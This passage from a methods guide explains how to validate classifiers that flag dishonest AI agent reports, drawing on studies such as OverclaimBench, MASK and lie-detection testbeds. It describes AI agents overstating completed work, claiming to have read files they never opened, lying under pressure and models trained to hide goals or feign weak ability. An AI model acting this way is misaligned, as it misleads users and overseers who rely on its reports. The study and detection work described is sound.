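The right-hand column shows the false positive rate that such a list would have had. It is slightly too low, because a real list would also have flagged 20 messages across the whole study that matched Dhuri's search pattern but did not claim completion. The table also counts a completion claim as honest whenever at least half of the hidden tests passed. This generous threshold could make the rate too high, but the effect is probably small, because by the final step the agents passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on average under every condition.

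Claude Code's rate is so low because it seldom announced that a task was complete, whereas Codex CLI usually did. None of the messages from Claude Code, Gemini CLI or OpenCode was an overclaim, yet a completion list would have flagged messages from Gemini CLI and OpenCode about five or six times as often as Claude Code's. An error rate that depends this much on an agent's phrasing can distort any comparison between models.

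"All tests pass" is an obvious candidate for an overclaiming list, but including it would have caused even more false alarms. The agent claimed that tests passed in 440 of the 504 messages (87%). These claims appear to be accurate, since the tests that came with the task failed in none of these cases. For Claude Code and Codex CLI, Dhuri could also read the commands, and both agents had run their tests before the final message in every step.

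Flags are much more accurate when the search also checks for failing hidden tests. Across the whole study, the software flagged 15 messages as overclaims because they contained a completion phrase and the hidden tests failed, and Dhuri confirmed 13 of them. One of the two rejected flags was for a message from Claude Code that began by stating that two functions were not implemented and asked for a decision. Dhuri first confirmed this flag and withdrew it only after rereading the message, so human reviewers can also mistake an honest message for an overclaim.

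Even the confirmed overclaims do not show that an agent said anything false. In the 11 from the main part of the study, all from Codex CLI, the agent's own tests had passed. The rules file specified an "idempotency key" for certain requests. This identifier prevents a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Codex CLI applied the rule to requests that the task had not mentioned. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the agent's program rejected their requests. In one case, the program passed one of three hidden tests, and the agent reported that the key was required and that all 17 of its own tests passed.

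Dhuri says the label records a gap between the report and the task, not a lie. The precision depends heavily on how an overclaim is defined. If it is a completion claim that the hidden tests contradict, 13 of the 15 flags (87%) are correct. If the claim must also conflict with what the agent had seen, the 11 Codex CLI cases become false positives and at most two flags (13%) are correct.

The study also tested patterns for honest disclosure, using three more sets of 45 runs each. In one set, agents encountered a shortcut that would delete data. In another, they encountered an instruction, planted in the project's files, to send away an access token. In the third, they encountered a recommendation for an invented software package. The classifier searched the agents' messages for requests for confirmation and for warnings about the planted material.

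| Disclosure | Confirmed messages | Found by the original pattern | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation before a destructive action | 28 | 7 | 75% |
| Warned about the planted instruction | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Warned about the planted package | 20 | 12 | 40% |

The pattern for confirmation requests missed the phrase "decision needed from a person", for example. A score that treated the absence of a known phrase as concealment would have flagged 21 of the 28 messages in which an agent did ask for confirmation, a false positive rate of 75% among agents that behaved as a careful user would want. The misses also affected the study's intended comparison. With the original patterns, agents appeared to ask for confirmation most often when they had a neutral file with no rules to check, but after the corrections they asked most often when they had no file at all.

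Dhuri was the only rater, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. Dhuri first read only the messages that the patterns had matched. Dhuri later used a broader search to find 70 possible misses and confirmed 68 of them, but by then knew which condition each message came from. Nobody read the messages that matched neither search, including 16 from the runs with the dangerous shortcut. The original pattern may therefore have missed more requests for confirmation than the table suggests. If all 16 messages contained one, the pattern found only 7 of 44 (16%) instead of 7 of 28 (25%).

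### Comparing a claim's words with the evidence

Many of these errors arise because the classifier sees only the report, but comparing the report's words with those of the evidence may not fix them. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) scored the overlap in vocabulary between claims and their sources. The average score was 0.780 for the 29 claims that the source supported and 0.890 for the 64 that it contradicted. The test set also included 12 claims that the source did not address. A classifier that treated a low score as a sign of dishonesty would tend to flag the honest claims first.

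This happens because a contradiction can keep nearly every word of the source. Suppose the source reads, "The council approved a budget of 40 million euros on 3 May." Changing 40 to 14 makes the claim false but leaves almost all the vocabulary in place. "Councillors passed the spending plan in spring" is an honest summary that shares hardly any words with the source. The team built its contradicted claims by making changes like the one from 40 to 14, so ordinary false claims might overlap less with their sources. A silent claim scored higher than a contradicted one in only about six of the 768 possible pairs.

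Ozturk and Aydiner then built a detector that compares numbers, dates, names, and whether a statement is positive or negative. On 95 new constructed claims, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims, or 12%. With so few supported claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 29%.

The detector did much worse on answers from a live system. When it flagged only contradictions, it caught 19 of 59 answers with invented content and wrongly flagged 34 of 137 clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. A stricter version, which also flagged claims the source did not address, caught 33 of the invented answers (56%), but its false positive rate rose to 34%. Neither version met the standard the team set in advance. These false positive rates are the closest available measurements of how often an automatic check flags statements labelled as sound, although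 they come from a detector that checks answers against evidence, not from a word list. Both researchers belong to the organisation that develops the system, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

False positives remain even when a scorer has documents containing the correct facts. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, uses such a scorer to find false statements and has it give a quotation and a reason for each flag. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of its flags were wrong, a precision of 77%. The false positive rate can't be calculated without knowing how many honest statements the scorer did not flag.

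## Choosing a ground truth that can be checked

A measured false positive rate depends on the labels as well as on the classifier. If some of the reports labelled honest are really dishonest, the classifier's correct flags on them will count as false positives. Let f be the true false positive rate, s the sensitivity, and c the share of dishonest reports among those labelled honest. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the words that the classifier looks for,

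measured false positive rate = (1 − c)·f + c·s.

With f = 5%, s = 70% and c = 10%, the measured rate is 11.5%, more than twice the true rate. A builder who saw that figure might delete phrases that were working well.

Researchers have taken their labels from several sources, which differ in cost and in the kinds of dishonesty they miss.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it costs | What it misses |
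|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the environment | Whether the promised result exists | A task whose correct end state a program can recognise | False accounts of how the agent got there |
| Hidden tests | Whether the software does what the tests require | Tests that match the user's request | Claims about anything outside the tests |
| Tool-call records | What the agent did and what output it received | Complete logs and a way to search them | Claims about reasoning, and true statements that mislead |
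| A belief elicited separately | Whether the model contradicts its own answer | Several extra questions per item | Omissions |
| A model trained to lie | Whether the model conceals something it learned in training | Training a model and checking what it knows | Kinds of lying that nobody trained |
| Opinion of a person or a model | Whether a reader finds the text dishonest | Little for a model, many hours for people | Anything the reader can't know |

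Final states, such as Advani's databases, and hidden tests, such as Dhuri's, measure the result of an agent's work but don't show what evidence the agent had when it wrote its report. They can therefore lead to an agent being labeled dishonest when it reported in good faith, or honest when it invented part of its account. For example, an agent that repaired a web page could be labeled honest even if it falsely claimed to have tested the page in three browsers.

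### Checking reports against tool calls

Smyth and colleagues used tool-call records as the ground truth for OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks. An agent has to audit the security of a billing service, review a company's server configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, turn a software team's backlog into a work plan, or check a set of mathematical proofs. Each task contains between 100 and 519 files. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The files for each task fit into the context window of every proprietary model, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unopened.

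Before the runs, a program listed the lines in each file that occur in no other file, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. A file counts as touched once one of these lines appears in the output of a tool that the agent or one of its subagents used. Seeing the file's name is not enough. In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched.

This measurement shows what the agent read, but not what its report claims. Smyth and colleagues used a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to determine that. They gave the judge the agent's final message, its saved report, and lists of the touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. The judge classified 152 of the incomplete reviews as disclosing the gap. The other 80.4% claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap, and the benchmark counts them as misleading.

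| Question | How OverclaimBench answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent receive any unique line from this file? | A program searches the tool output |
| What share of the unique lines did it receive? | A program searches the tool output |
| Did it receive all the evidence for a planted defect? | A program searches for lines that the researchers registered in advance |
| Did an incomplete review claim full coverage, omit the gap or disclose it? | The judge reads the report |
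| Did the report identify the planted defect? | The judge reads the report |

To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it label all 774 incomplete reviews eight more times. It gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of them, and most of the disagreements were over whether a report contained a false claim or only left something out. The labels are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong, because the judge can make the same mistake every time. Checking whether they are correct requires people to read a sample of the reports.

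Some reports are hard to classify even with the tool log. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent never saw the contents of 85 of the files. The judge labelled the report an omission. Another reader might call the sentence an honest description of a weaker check, or a deliberate attempt to sound thorough.

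Two runs of the proof review show why a lexical classifier needs this kind of ground truth. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, although it had opened only one. GPT-5.6-sol also reported that it had read all 240, and the log contains text from every file. A classifier that flags phrases such as "read all 240" would flag both reports.

But GPT-5.6-sol had received only 57% of the unique lines. OverclaimBench is deliberately lenient when counting overclaims, because a careful reviewer may search files instead of reading them from start to finish. This leniency makes its rule a poor way to choose honest examples. Of the 366 runs that touched every file, 17.8%, or about 65, read less than half of the lines. If all of these claimed a complete reading, a validation set that labelled the 366 reports honest would have c = 17.8%. With f and s as before, the measured false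 positive rate would then be about 17% instead of 5%. It would be safer to take honest claims of complete reading from the 19.3% of all runs, about 220, in which the agent received every unique line.

The planted defects help check the tool-call measurement. When an agent had received all the evidence for a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when some or all of the evidence was missing. If the program had often overlooked files that agents had read, the 1.8% figure would probably be much higher. The defects also show that the false claims matter to users. Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file.

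The log of tool calls is a better ground truth for claims about reading, such as "I read the file", than for claims about checking, such as "I verified the proof". Some agents received a faulty proof, approved it, and said that they had checked the argument line by line. Their reports gave the faulty step in its correct form, as if they had recalled the standard proof rather than examined the one in the file. The log shows that the agent received the text, but not whether it compared each line with the one before.

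The percentages also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread out because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

### Errors in real work reports

Yang and colleagues studied conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the agent's earlier actions and the output of those actions. They could determine what had gone wrong in 339 of the 395 claims. For the other 56, about one in seven, the records did not establish the relevant facts.

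| Type of error | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent gave the wrong number of pending tasks |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of a fault without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent cited a health check of an older version as proof that the new one worked |

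(A claim can have more than one type of error, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

An incorrect file count is a good test of what a lexical classifier can detect. An agent added four to-do files to a folder that contained six and reported, "Pending todos: 6 → 14". The correct total was ten. Changing 14 to 10 would make the report true and leave its words the same, so finding the error requires counting the files.

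In another case, an agent repaired a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program that normally runs it. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A word list that treats "should" as a hedge would have wrongly counted the word as a sign of honesty.

This collection of errors can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because it contains no honest claims. It also leaves out false claims that users never noticed. The team's random sample of 435 work reports is therefore more useful for validation. One researcher compared each report with the records, and another verified the labels. They found no unfaithful claim in 273 of the reports, which can serve as honest examples.

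Even with full records, the annotators needed a rule for how much evidence a claim requires. One agent said that an installation command had generated a file. The agent never checked that the file existed, but it was absent beforehand, the command succeeded, and the command normally creates it. The annotators accepted the claim, while an automated detector that the same team built rejected it as unconfirmed. Neither decision is obviously wrong, but a classifier's error rate will depend on which rule the labels follow.

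### Comparing a statement with a belief

Tool logs help little when a model answers from general knowledge. If it gives a false date for a battle, it may be lying or mistaken. The MASK benchmark separates these possibilities by asking the model about the same fact under different conditions.

Each of the 1,500 examples in Ren and colleagues' benchmark concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They first give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement that the true figure would undermine. Then they ask about the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A language-model judge extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers. If the model consistently gives one answer when asked neutrally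 and a different one under pressure, the benchmark counts the pressured answer as a lie. If the model avoids the question under pressure, or its neutral answers disagree, the benchmark records that separately.

The correct answer to the proposition plays no part in this comparison. It matters only for accuracy, which the benchmark measures by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, those that had used more computing power in training were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. A ground truth that only checked the facts would have made the larger models look more honest. (These were models available by early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones.)

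The labels are still imperfect. When the researchers extracted the answers by hand for a sample of 150 examples, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. MASK also covers only false statements, not misleading omissions. Its scenarios include intent to deceive, but the benchmark does not test for that intent in each response.

This method would need changes before it could label agents' final reports. If an evaluator neutrally asked an agent "Did you run the tests?" after it had finished, the agent might repeat a false claim to stay consistent with its report, and the comparison would not reveal the lie. Where a log exists, it is a safer way to check such claims.

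### Models trained to lie

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) assembled five testbeds where they could be more confident about what a model was hiding. Three used models trained to lie or conceal something, and the other two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released.

| Testbed | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
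| Harm Pressure | Answers a multiple-choice question wrongly when the user plans to cause harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Answers mathematics problems wrongly | It answers correctly when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Denies having an encrypted instruction | It obeys such instructions in other replies |
| Auditing game | Denies having a hidden goal | It writes about the goal when certain prompts take it out of its usual role |
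| MASK | Makes a false statement under pressure | It answers correctly without the pressure |

These testbeds add labels for statements that cannot be checked against a tool log, such as a model's account of its own instructions or goals. They also allow fair tests of detectors, because the researchers know which replies are lies but can withhold that knowledge from the detector. The simplest detector was the model itself, which read a transcript of its own reply and judged whether it contained false statements, with an average AUROC of 0.82. After the researchers trained the model on unrelated examples of honesty, the average rose to 0.88, the best result in the study. Methods that examined the model's internal activations did worse.

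Nobody ran a word list on these transcripts, but the examples suggest that one would perform poorly. In one example, the model denies having a secret instruction by saying "I'm not aware of any", which a model without one could honestly say. The phrase also contains "not aware of", one of the strings that *Alignment for Honesty* counts as admissions of ignorance, so its list would have classified this lie as an honest "I don't know". In Harm Pressure, the model's whole answer is a letter in brackets, so a word list would have no words to match.

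The lies in the trained models are also artificial. A model trained on examples to deny something may repeat their phrasing, and a trained word-frequency classifier could score well by detecting that phrasing. Such a score would be weak evidence that the classifier can detect when an agent exaggerates its work without having been trained to.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels are open to dispute. The password-locked model answers incorrectly by default, so it may believe its wrong answers. To test this, they had the model continue the conversation by writing the user's next message. It conceded an error in 77% of the conversations where its solution was wrong, but also in 40% of those where it was right. This suggests that a model's admissions alone may not be a reliable ground truth. Yang and colleagues were right to check the agents' admissions against the records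 before classifying the errors.

In four of the five testbeds, the labels for lie detection come from a Claude model that had access to the hidden facts. This makes its task much easier than the detector's, though it can still make mistakes. For Harm Pressure, the labels depend on an answer key to questions that a language model wrote. Wang and colleagues print an example, a question about which tool best captures the login details of a wireless network. They describe a signal booster as the correct choice and an attack that records network traffic as an incorrect one, which seems reversed. This may only be a slip in the presentation, but it shows why someone should read a sample of any answer key.

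### When the honest answer is unavailable

A factually correct ground truth can still give a misleading measure of honesty. Bronder (2026) demonstrates this with a text adventure in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*. The player, the language model GLM-5.2, explores connected sites in search of a target. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, narrates the game and translates the player's prose into moves. The game engine is an ordinary program that stores the target's location, so it can score the player's verdict without a judge.

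The engine ends the game with a win as soon as the player marks the right site with the right token. A player that stops and declares its quest complete is therefore always wrong, because completing the quest would already have ended the game. This means these games contain no honest use of "complete" on which to test a classifier.

A false verdict is not always dishonest. The player initially did not know how the game decided that the quest was complete. In a later series of games, the player most often gave a false "complete" after reaching a site that another character had named. A player that trusted the character could sincerely believe that the quest was complete.

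In the first series, a player that stopped could give only two verdicts, "complete" or "unreachable". Bronder then added a third, "incomplete", and ran the same four maps ten times each.

| Outcome | Two verdicts allowed | Three verdicts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Unreachable | 16 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Incomplete | Not available | 28 of 40 |
| Ran out of moves | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

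The number of strong claims, meaning "complete" or "unreachable", fell from 38 to 7. The same model played both series, so anyone who had seen only the first would have formed a much worse opinion of it. Some of the change could have another cause, since the series ran at different times and the company hosting the model may have altered something in between. It's also unclear whether the model chose "incomplete" because it judged its evidence weak or because that verdict was always safe.

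In another experiment, Bronder added one sentence to the player's instructions, explaining that only marking the target with its token would complete the quest. False verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. But the number of games that ended in any verdict also fell, from 43 to 10, because players spent more of their moves testing combinations of sites and tokens. Among the games that ended in a verdict, 18 of 43 verdicts (42%) were false without the added sentence and none of 10 were false with it. If the underlying rate had remained 42%, the probability of ten verdicts without an error would have been about 0.4%. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the games as independent, although they used only six maps.

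The record of what the player said was also sometimes wrong. In one game the player wrote, "But I do not halt yet", and the translating model recorded this as a decision to stop with the verdict "complete". In a series of 300 games, 256 ended in a recorded verdict. Of those, Bronder found 11 in which the player had not clearly decided to stop, and 10 of the 11 had the verdict "complete". A comparison with the engine would count all 10 as false claims by the player.

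Bronder recommends four checks before anyone treats a model's verdicts as evidence about its honesty:

- Allow a weaker answer, such as "incomplete", and measure how many verdicts move to it.
- Run a version that explains what counts as success. If the false verdicts disappear, the hidden rule may have caused them.
- Report how often the model reached a verdict, and calculate error rates among those cases as well as among all runs.
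- Repeat each set-up at least ten times and report the spread of outcomes. In the first series, no single outcome reached eight out of ten on three of the four maps.

These checks take little work compared with building a new benchmark. The evidence for them comes from one player model in one invented world, and nobody has replicated it. Bronder discloses that Claude Fable 5 led the analysis and wrote substantial parts of the paper. The logs are public, so others can recompute the counts.

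### Opinions and the quality of labels

When no record or engine can supply the answer, researchers rely on a reader's judgment. Bronder's work includes a small test of how far such judgments agree. Two people and three language models judged whether players who had failed to find the target used certain language in their final messages, such as declaring that the journey itself had been the point. All five judged the same 28 cases, which an earlier reader had picked out as likely examples. One said yes in 15 cases and another in 26, and all five agreed on only nine. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how strict to be. When the most lenient human reader got clearer rules for nine disputed cases, he changed only two of the seven judgments that had been too generous.

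A false positive rate measured against the strictest of these readers could differ greatly from one measured against the most lenient. A "truthfulness" or "honesty" score based only on a reader's rating has the same weakness, whether the reader is a person or a model. A reader without access to the facts may also be influenced by the same confident wording that the word list detects, in which case agreement between the rating and the word list would show only that they share a bias.

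Studies of language models could record a level of ground truth for each dataset, as research on human lies does. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) does this for 41 datasets containing 387,995 statements. The most common level, given to 22 of the datasets, is "clear but non-verifiable". One dataset at this level contains accounts of memorable experiences that people had either lived through or imagined. The researchers know which kind of account each person was supposed to write, but nobody can confirm that the events in the supposedly true accounts happened.

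A validation set for agents' reports could grade each label in a similar way. The label on a claim to have read a file that never reached the agent would get the top grade, because a program can establish the contradiction. The judge's decision that "compiled all 221 modules" hides a gap would get a lower grade, because it combines a measured fact with an interpretation. A reader's impression that a report sounds evasive would get the lowest grade. The builder could then calculate the false positive rate for each grade and see whether the overall rate depends on the weaker labels.

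The evidence for each label should be stored with it. Borgese and colleagues identified 134 datasets for their archive but could obtain only 49. They wrote to 82 researchers about the missing ones; 11 replied, and three of those sent data. For agents, the evidence includes the tool output, the user's request and the version of each file, all of which are needed to recheck a disputed label.

### Honest and dishonest items

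A validation set needs both dishonest and honest reports, and the honest ones should include the kinds of sentence that the word list is meant to catch. If every honest report admits a failure and every dishonest one claims success, a list of completion phrases will look nearly perfect, but it may then flag most of the honest agents that finish their work. OverclaimBench includes honest reports that truthfully claim full coverage and others that disclose a gap, but disclosures are scarce for some models. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol each disclosed the gap in only three incomplete reviews, too few to estimate an error rate for either model.

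The task must also allow an honest answer. In Harm Pressure, Claude often refused to answer users who planned harm, so the researchers forced its reply to begin with an opening bracket, which made it choose an option. The resulting labels record which answer the model gives when it can't refuse, but they are weak evidence of how often it would mislead a user if it could decline. The OverclaimBench instructions, by contrast, ask the agent to describe the scope of its review, which gives an agent that has skipped files an obvious place to disclose it. In one run of the proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported there that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it had left unread.

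## Running the validation study

The validation study compares the classifier's flags with ground-truth labels, using reports that nobody consulted while building the word list. It has six steps:

1. Try out the labelling rule on a pilot sample.
2. Freeze the rule and the classifier, and write down what results would make the classifier acceptable.
3. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged reports for each model and type of task.
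4. Have two people label each report from the agent's record without seeing the flag.
5. Calculate the sensitivity and the false positive rate, with intervals.
6. Apply the acceptance rule.

Crayton (2026) carried out a study much like this in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists. Some follow-up prompts asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it, for example by insisting that the film existed. An automatic scorer decided whether each response made an unsupported claim, using rules for clear cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. Two other language models labelled samples of the responses to check the scorer. Crayton knew that the films did not exist, but no person checked whether the two models had labelled the responses correctly.

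### The pilot

A labelling rule that seems clear at first usually seems less clear after it has been applied to twenty real reports. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, described in 2025 how it refined such rules while looking for agents that cheat on tests. It started with "overzealous" reviewers, language models given very simple criteria such as flagging every internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the criteria. Starting with broad criteria makes sense because people can discard false alarms but will probably never see a case that no reviewer flagged.

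CAISI used several reviewer models and treated their disagreements as a sign that a rule was unclear. The reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had completed its task, but became more reliable once CAISI gave them the outcome and the intended solution. People who label final reports will need the same information, along with examples of what does and doesn't count as an overclaim.

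For overclaims, the pilot should settle cases like these invented ones:

- An agent writes "The export works" without opening the exported file, then adds, "Tell me if anything looks off." The second sentence doesn't tell the user what the agent left unchecked. A sensible rule accepts a caveat only if it names the gap.
- An agent says that every link on a page works and corrects itself two messages later. If the unit is the message, the first one is still an overclaim.
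- An agent predicts that a change "should halve the loading time". This is a forecast, but it becomes an overclaim if the final report presents it as a measurement.
- The log breaks off before the step that the agent describes. The labeller should record that the evidence is missing instead of guessing.

The pilot reports can't also serve as test reports.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged reports

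Suppose an archive holds 10,000 final reports by one model on one type of task, and the classifier flags 1,000 of them. The labellers read random samples of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged reports.

| | In the archive | Read | Dishonest | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 10 | 190 |

Measuring sensitivity and the false positive rate requires reading unflagged reports as well as flagged ones. The 200 flagged reports give a precision of 60%, which implies about 600 correct flags and 400 false ones in the archive. But both rates also depend on how many of the 9,000 unflagged reports are dishonest. If none are, the sensitivity is 100% and the false positive rate is 4%. If half are, the sensitivity is 600 / 5,100, or 12%, and the false positive rate is 8%. Dhuri at first read only the messages that the search patterns had matched, and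 so missed three-quarters of the agents' requests for confirmation.

Reading both groups solves this problem but creates another. Half of the sample has flags, compared with a tenth of the archive. Simply adding up the sample would give a false positive rate of 80 / 270, or 30%, and a sensitivity of 120 / 130, or 92%. Both are far too high. The remedy is to weight each report by the number of archive reports it represents, which is 1,000 / 200 = 5 for a flagged report and 9,000 / 200 = 45 for an unflagged one:

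false positive rate = (80 × 5) / (80 × 5 + 190 × 45) = 400 / 8,950 ≈ 4.5%

sensitivity = (120 × 5) / (120 × 5 + 10 × 45) = 600 / 1,050 ≈ 57%

The sensitivity estimate is less certain than the 130 dishonest reports suggest, because 10 of them carry almost half the total weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,050² / 23,250, or about 47. The estimate is roughly as precise as one from 47 equally weighted reports.

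*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of weighting to estimate how much of what users see breaks the platform's rules. Because violations are rare, Pinterest samples more heavily from items that a separate model scores as high-risk. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample. The risk score affects an item's chance of selection but never its label, and that chance is never zero. Someone building a word list could similarly sample more of the unflagged reports from failed tasks, where false claims of success are more likely, but the weights would then have to reflect the different chances of selection.

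A sample that overrepresents difficult cases can be very misleading if it isn't weighted to correct for this. In Crayton's study, the scorer had a sensitivity of 66% and a precision of 68% on 550 responses that deliberately overrepresented difficult cases. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the same scorer had a sensitivity of 97% and a precision of 87%. The difficult sample was useful for finding faults in the scorer, but its figures don't describe the scorer's performance across the whole study.

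Each model and type of task needs its own sample because error rates may not carry over between them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, reports a language-model judge's errors on 164 pairs of items from peer reviews. None of these pairs compared two human reviewers, but the study applied the same error rates to such pairs, an assumption it calls plausible but untested. Models being compared should also do the same tasks. In ordinary use, people may give one model routine edits and another difficult repairs, so the models' reports would differ even if the models were equally honest.

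### Labelling from the record

Labellers who know that a report was flagged may search it harder for faults, which would make the classifier look better than it is. They should therefore see flagged and unflagged reports in random order, with no highlighting on the phrases that triggered a flag. Crayton gave the two models the responses but not the automatic labels or the study's hypotheses.

Both labellers should finish before they discuss any disagreement, and the study should report how often they agreed at that point. Raw agreement can sound better than it is when dishonest reports are rare. Suppose each labeller calls 10% of the reports dishonest. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

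kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With an observed agreement of 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Crayton's two models agreed on 94 of 96 responses from the balanced sample, a kappa of 0.96. But those responses came from only four of the six prompt conditions, excluding the one with the most false positives. Two language models may also make the same mistakes.

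Labelling errors distort the estimated sensitivity most when dishonest reports are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are dishonest, and the labellers recognise 90 of them but also mislabel 45 (5%) of the honest reports. A third of the 135 reports labelled dishonest are then honest. If the classifier's true sensitivity is 70% and its false positive rate is 5%, its measured sensitivity will be only about 48%, assuming the labellers' errors are unrelated to the classifier's. The measured false positive rate rises only to just under 6%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same pattern in simulated evaluations of medical diagnostic models. A second reading of every report labelled dishonest is therefore a good use of limited time, as long as the labellers still don't know which reports the classifier flagged.

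### Readers' impressions are a different standard

Showing people the reports and asking which ones seem dishonest would be much easier. Whether this is good enough depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun et al., 2022) studied two ways US politicians present themselves as honest. "Belief-speaking" appeals to sincere opinions and feelings, while "truth-seeking" appeals to evidence. The team listed 37 words for each, including "believe", "feel" and "genuinely" for belief-speaking and "evidence", "fact" and "proof" for truth-seeking. A program then measured how close a tweet's words were in meaning to each list.

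About 50 people rated 98 candidate words for the two lists, and the team kept 61 on their original list, moved 13 to the other and dropped 24. To test the scores, another group of 50 people rated 60 tweets. Measured against the majority rating, the scores had an AUROC of 0.82 for belief-speaking and 0.77 for truth-seeking. The test was fairly easy because all the tweets came from the top or bottom quarter of the scores.

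This is suitable evidence for a measure of how politicians talk, which is what the team wanted. But the readers did not check whether the tweets were true, so their ratings can't show that belief-speaking indicates falsehood. For information quality, the team used a company's ratings of the websites that the politicians linked to. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a rating 12.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. Among Democrats, the main analysis found no significant relationship. The same score therefore had a different connection with source quality in each party, which the readers' ratings could not have revealed. (Even the website ratings are only a proxy, since an unreliable site can publish a true story.)

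In agents' reports, a word list might flag "I rigorously verified every figure" but not "The figures are fine", and readers might likewise distrust the first statement and accept the second, even if only the first agent had opened the file.

### Ambiguous reports

Some reports are hard to label even when two careful people have the full record. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to handle such cases in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a study of two Qwen3 models whose Chinese developer had trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which suggests that they knew the facts. The team compiled a list of facts for each of 90 questions. Another language model then scored each response, except refusals, from 0 to 100 for honesty and noted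 which facts the response mentioned or contradicted.

The main test of lie detectors left out responses on which these measures conflicted. The team repeated the test with a stricter definition and with one that kept every response.

| Definition | Truthful | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Score above 50, over half the facts mentioned, none contradicted | Score of 50 or less, at most half the facts mentioned |
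| Strict | Score of 70 or more, over 60% of the facts mentioned, none contradicted | Score below 25, under 10% of the facts mentioned |
| Inclusive | Score above 50 | Every other response |

Casademunt and colleagues report that the alternatives did not change the results qualitatively. This is reassuring, but their detectors were language models and programs that read a model's internal activity. A word list might depend more on the definition, because hedges are likely to appear in half-evasive answers. Language models also supplied both the facts and the scores behind the labels, a weakness that no choice of threshold can fix. The team cites the high accuracy of one detector, GPT-4.1 mini, to support its threshold, but the facts had come from the same model.

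Leaving out ambiguous reports tends to make a classifier look better because it removes the hardest cases, but the classifier will still have to score such reports in use. A study can show how much this matters by calculating the rates in several ways. Suppose the classifier flags 16 of 200 honest reports, 70 of 100 dishonest reports, and 15 of 30 ambiguous reports, and that all reports have equal weight.

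| Treatment of ambiguous reports | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 16 / 200 = 8% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Count them as honest | 31 / 230 = 13% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Count them as dishonest | 16 / 200 = 8% | 85 / 130 = 65% |

The builder should choose the main treatment before seeing the flags and publish the results from the other treatments beside it. Separating reports with unclear wording from those with an incomplete record also helps, because better instructions may resolve the unclear ones. Reports with incomplete records may be concentrated in sessions that crashed, and leaving them out would then remove many of the failures that agents might misreport.

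### Sample sizes and the acceptance rule

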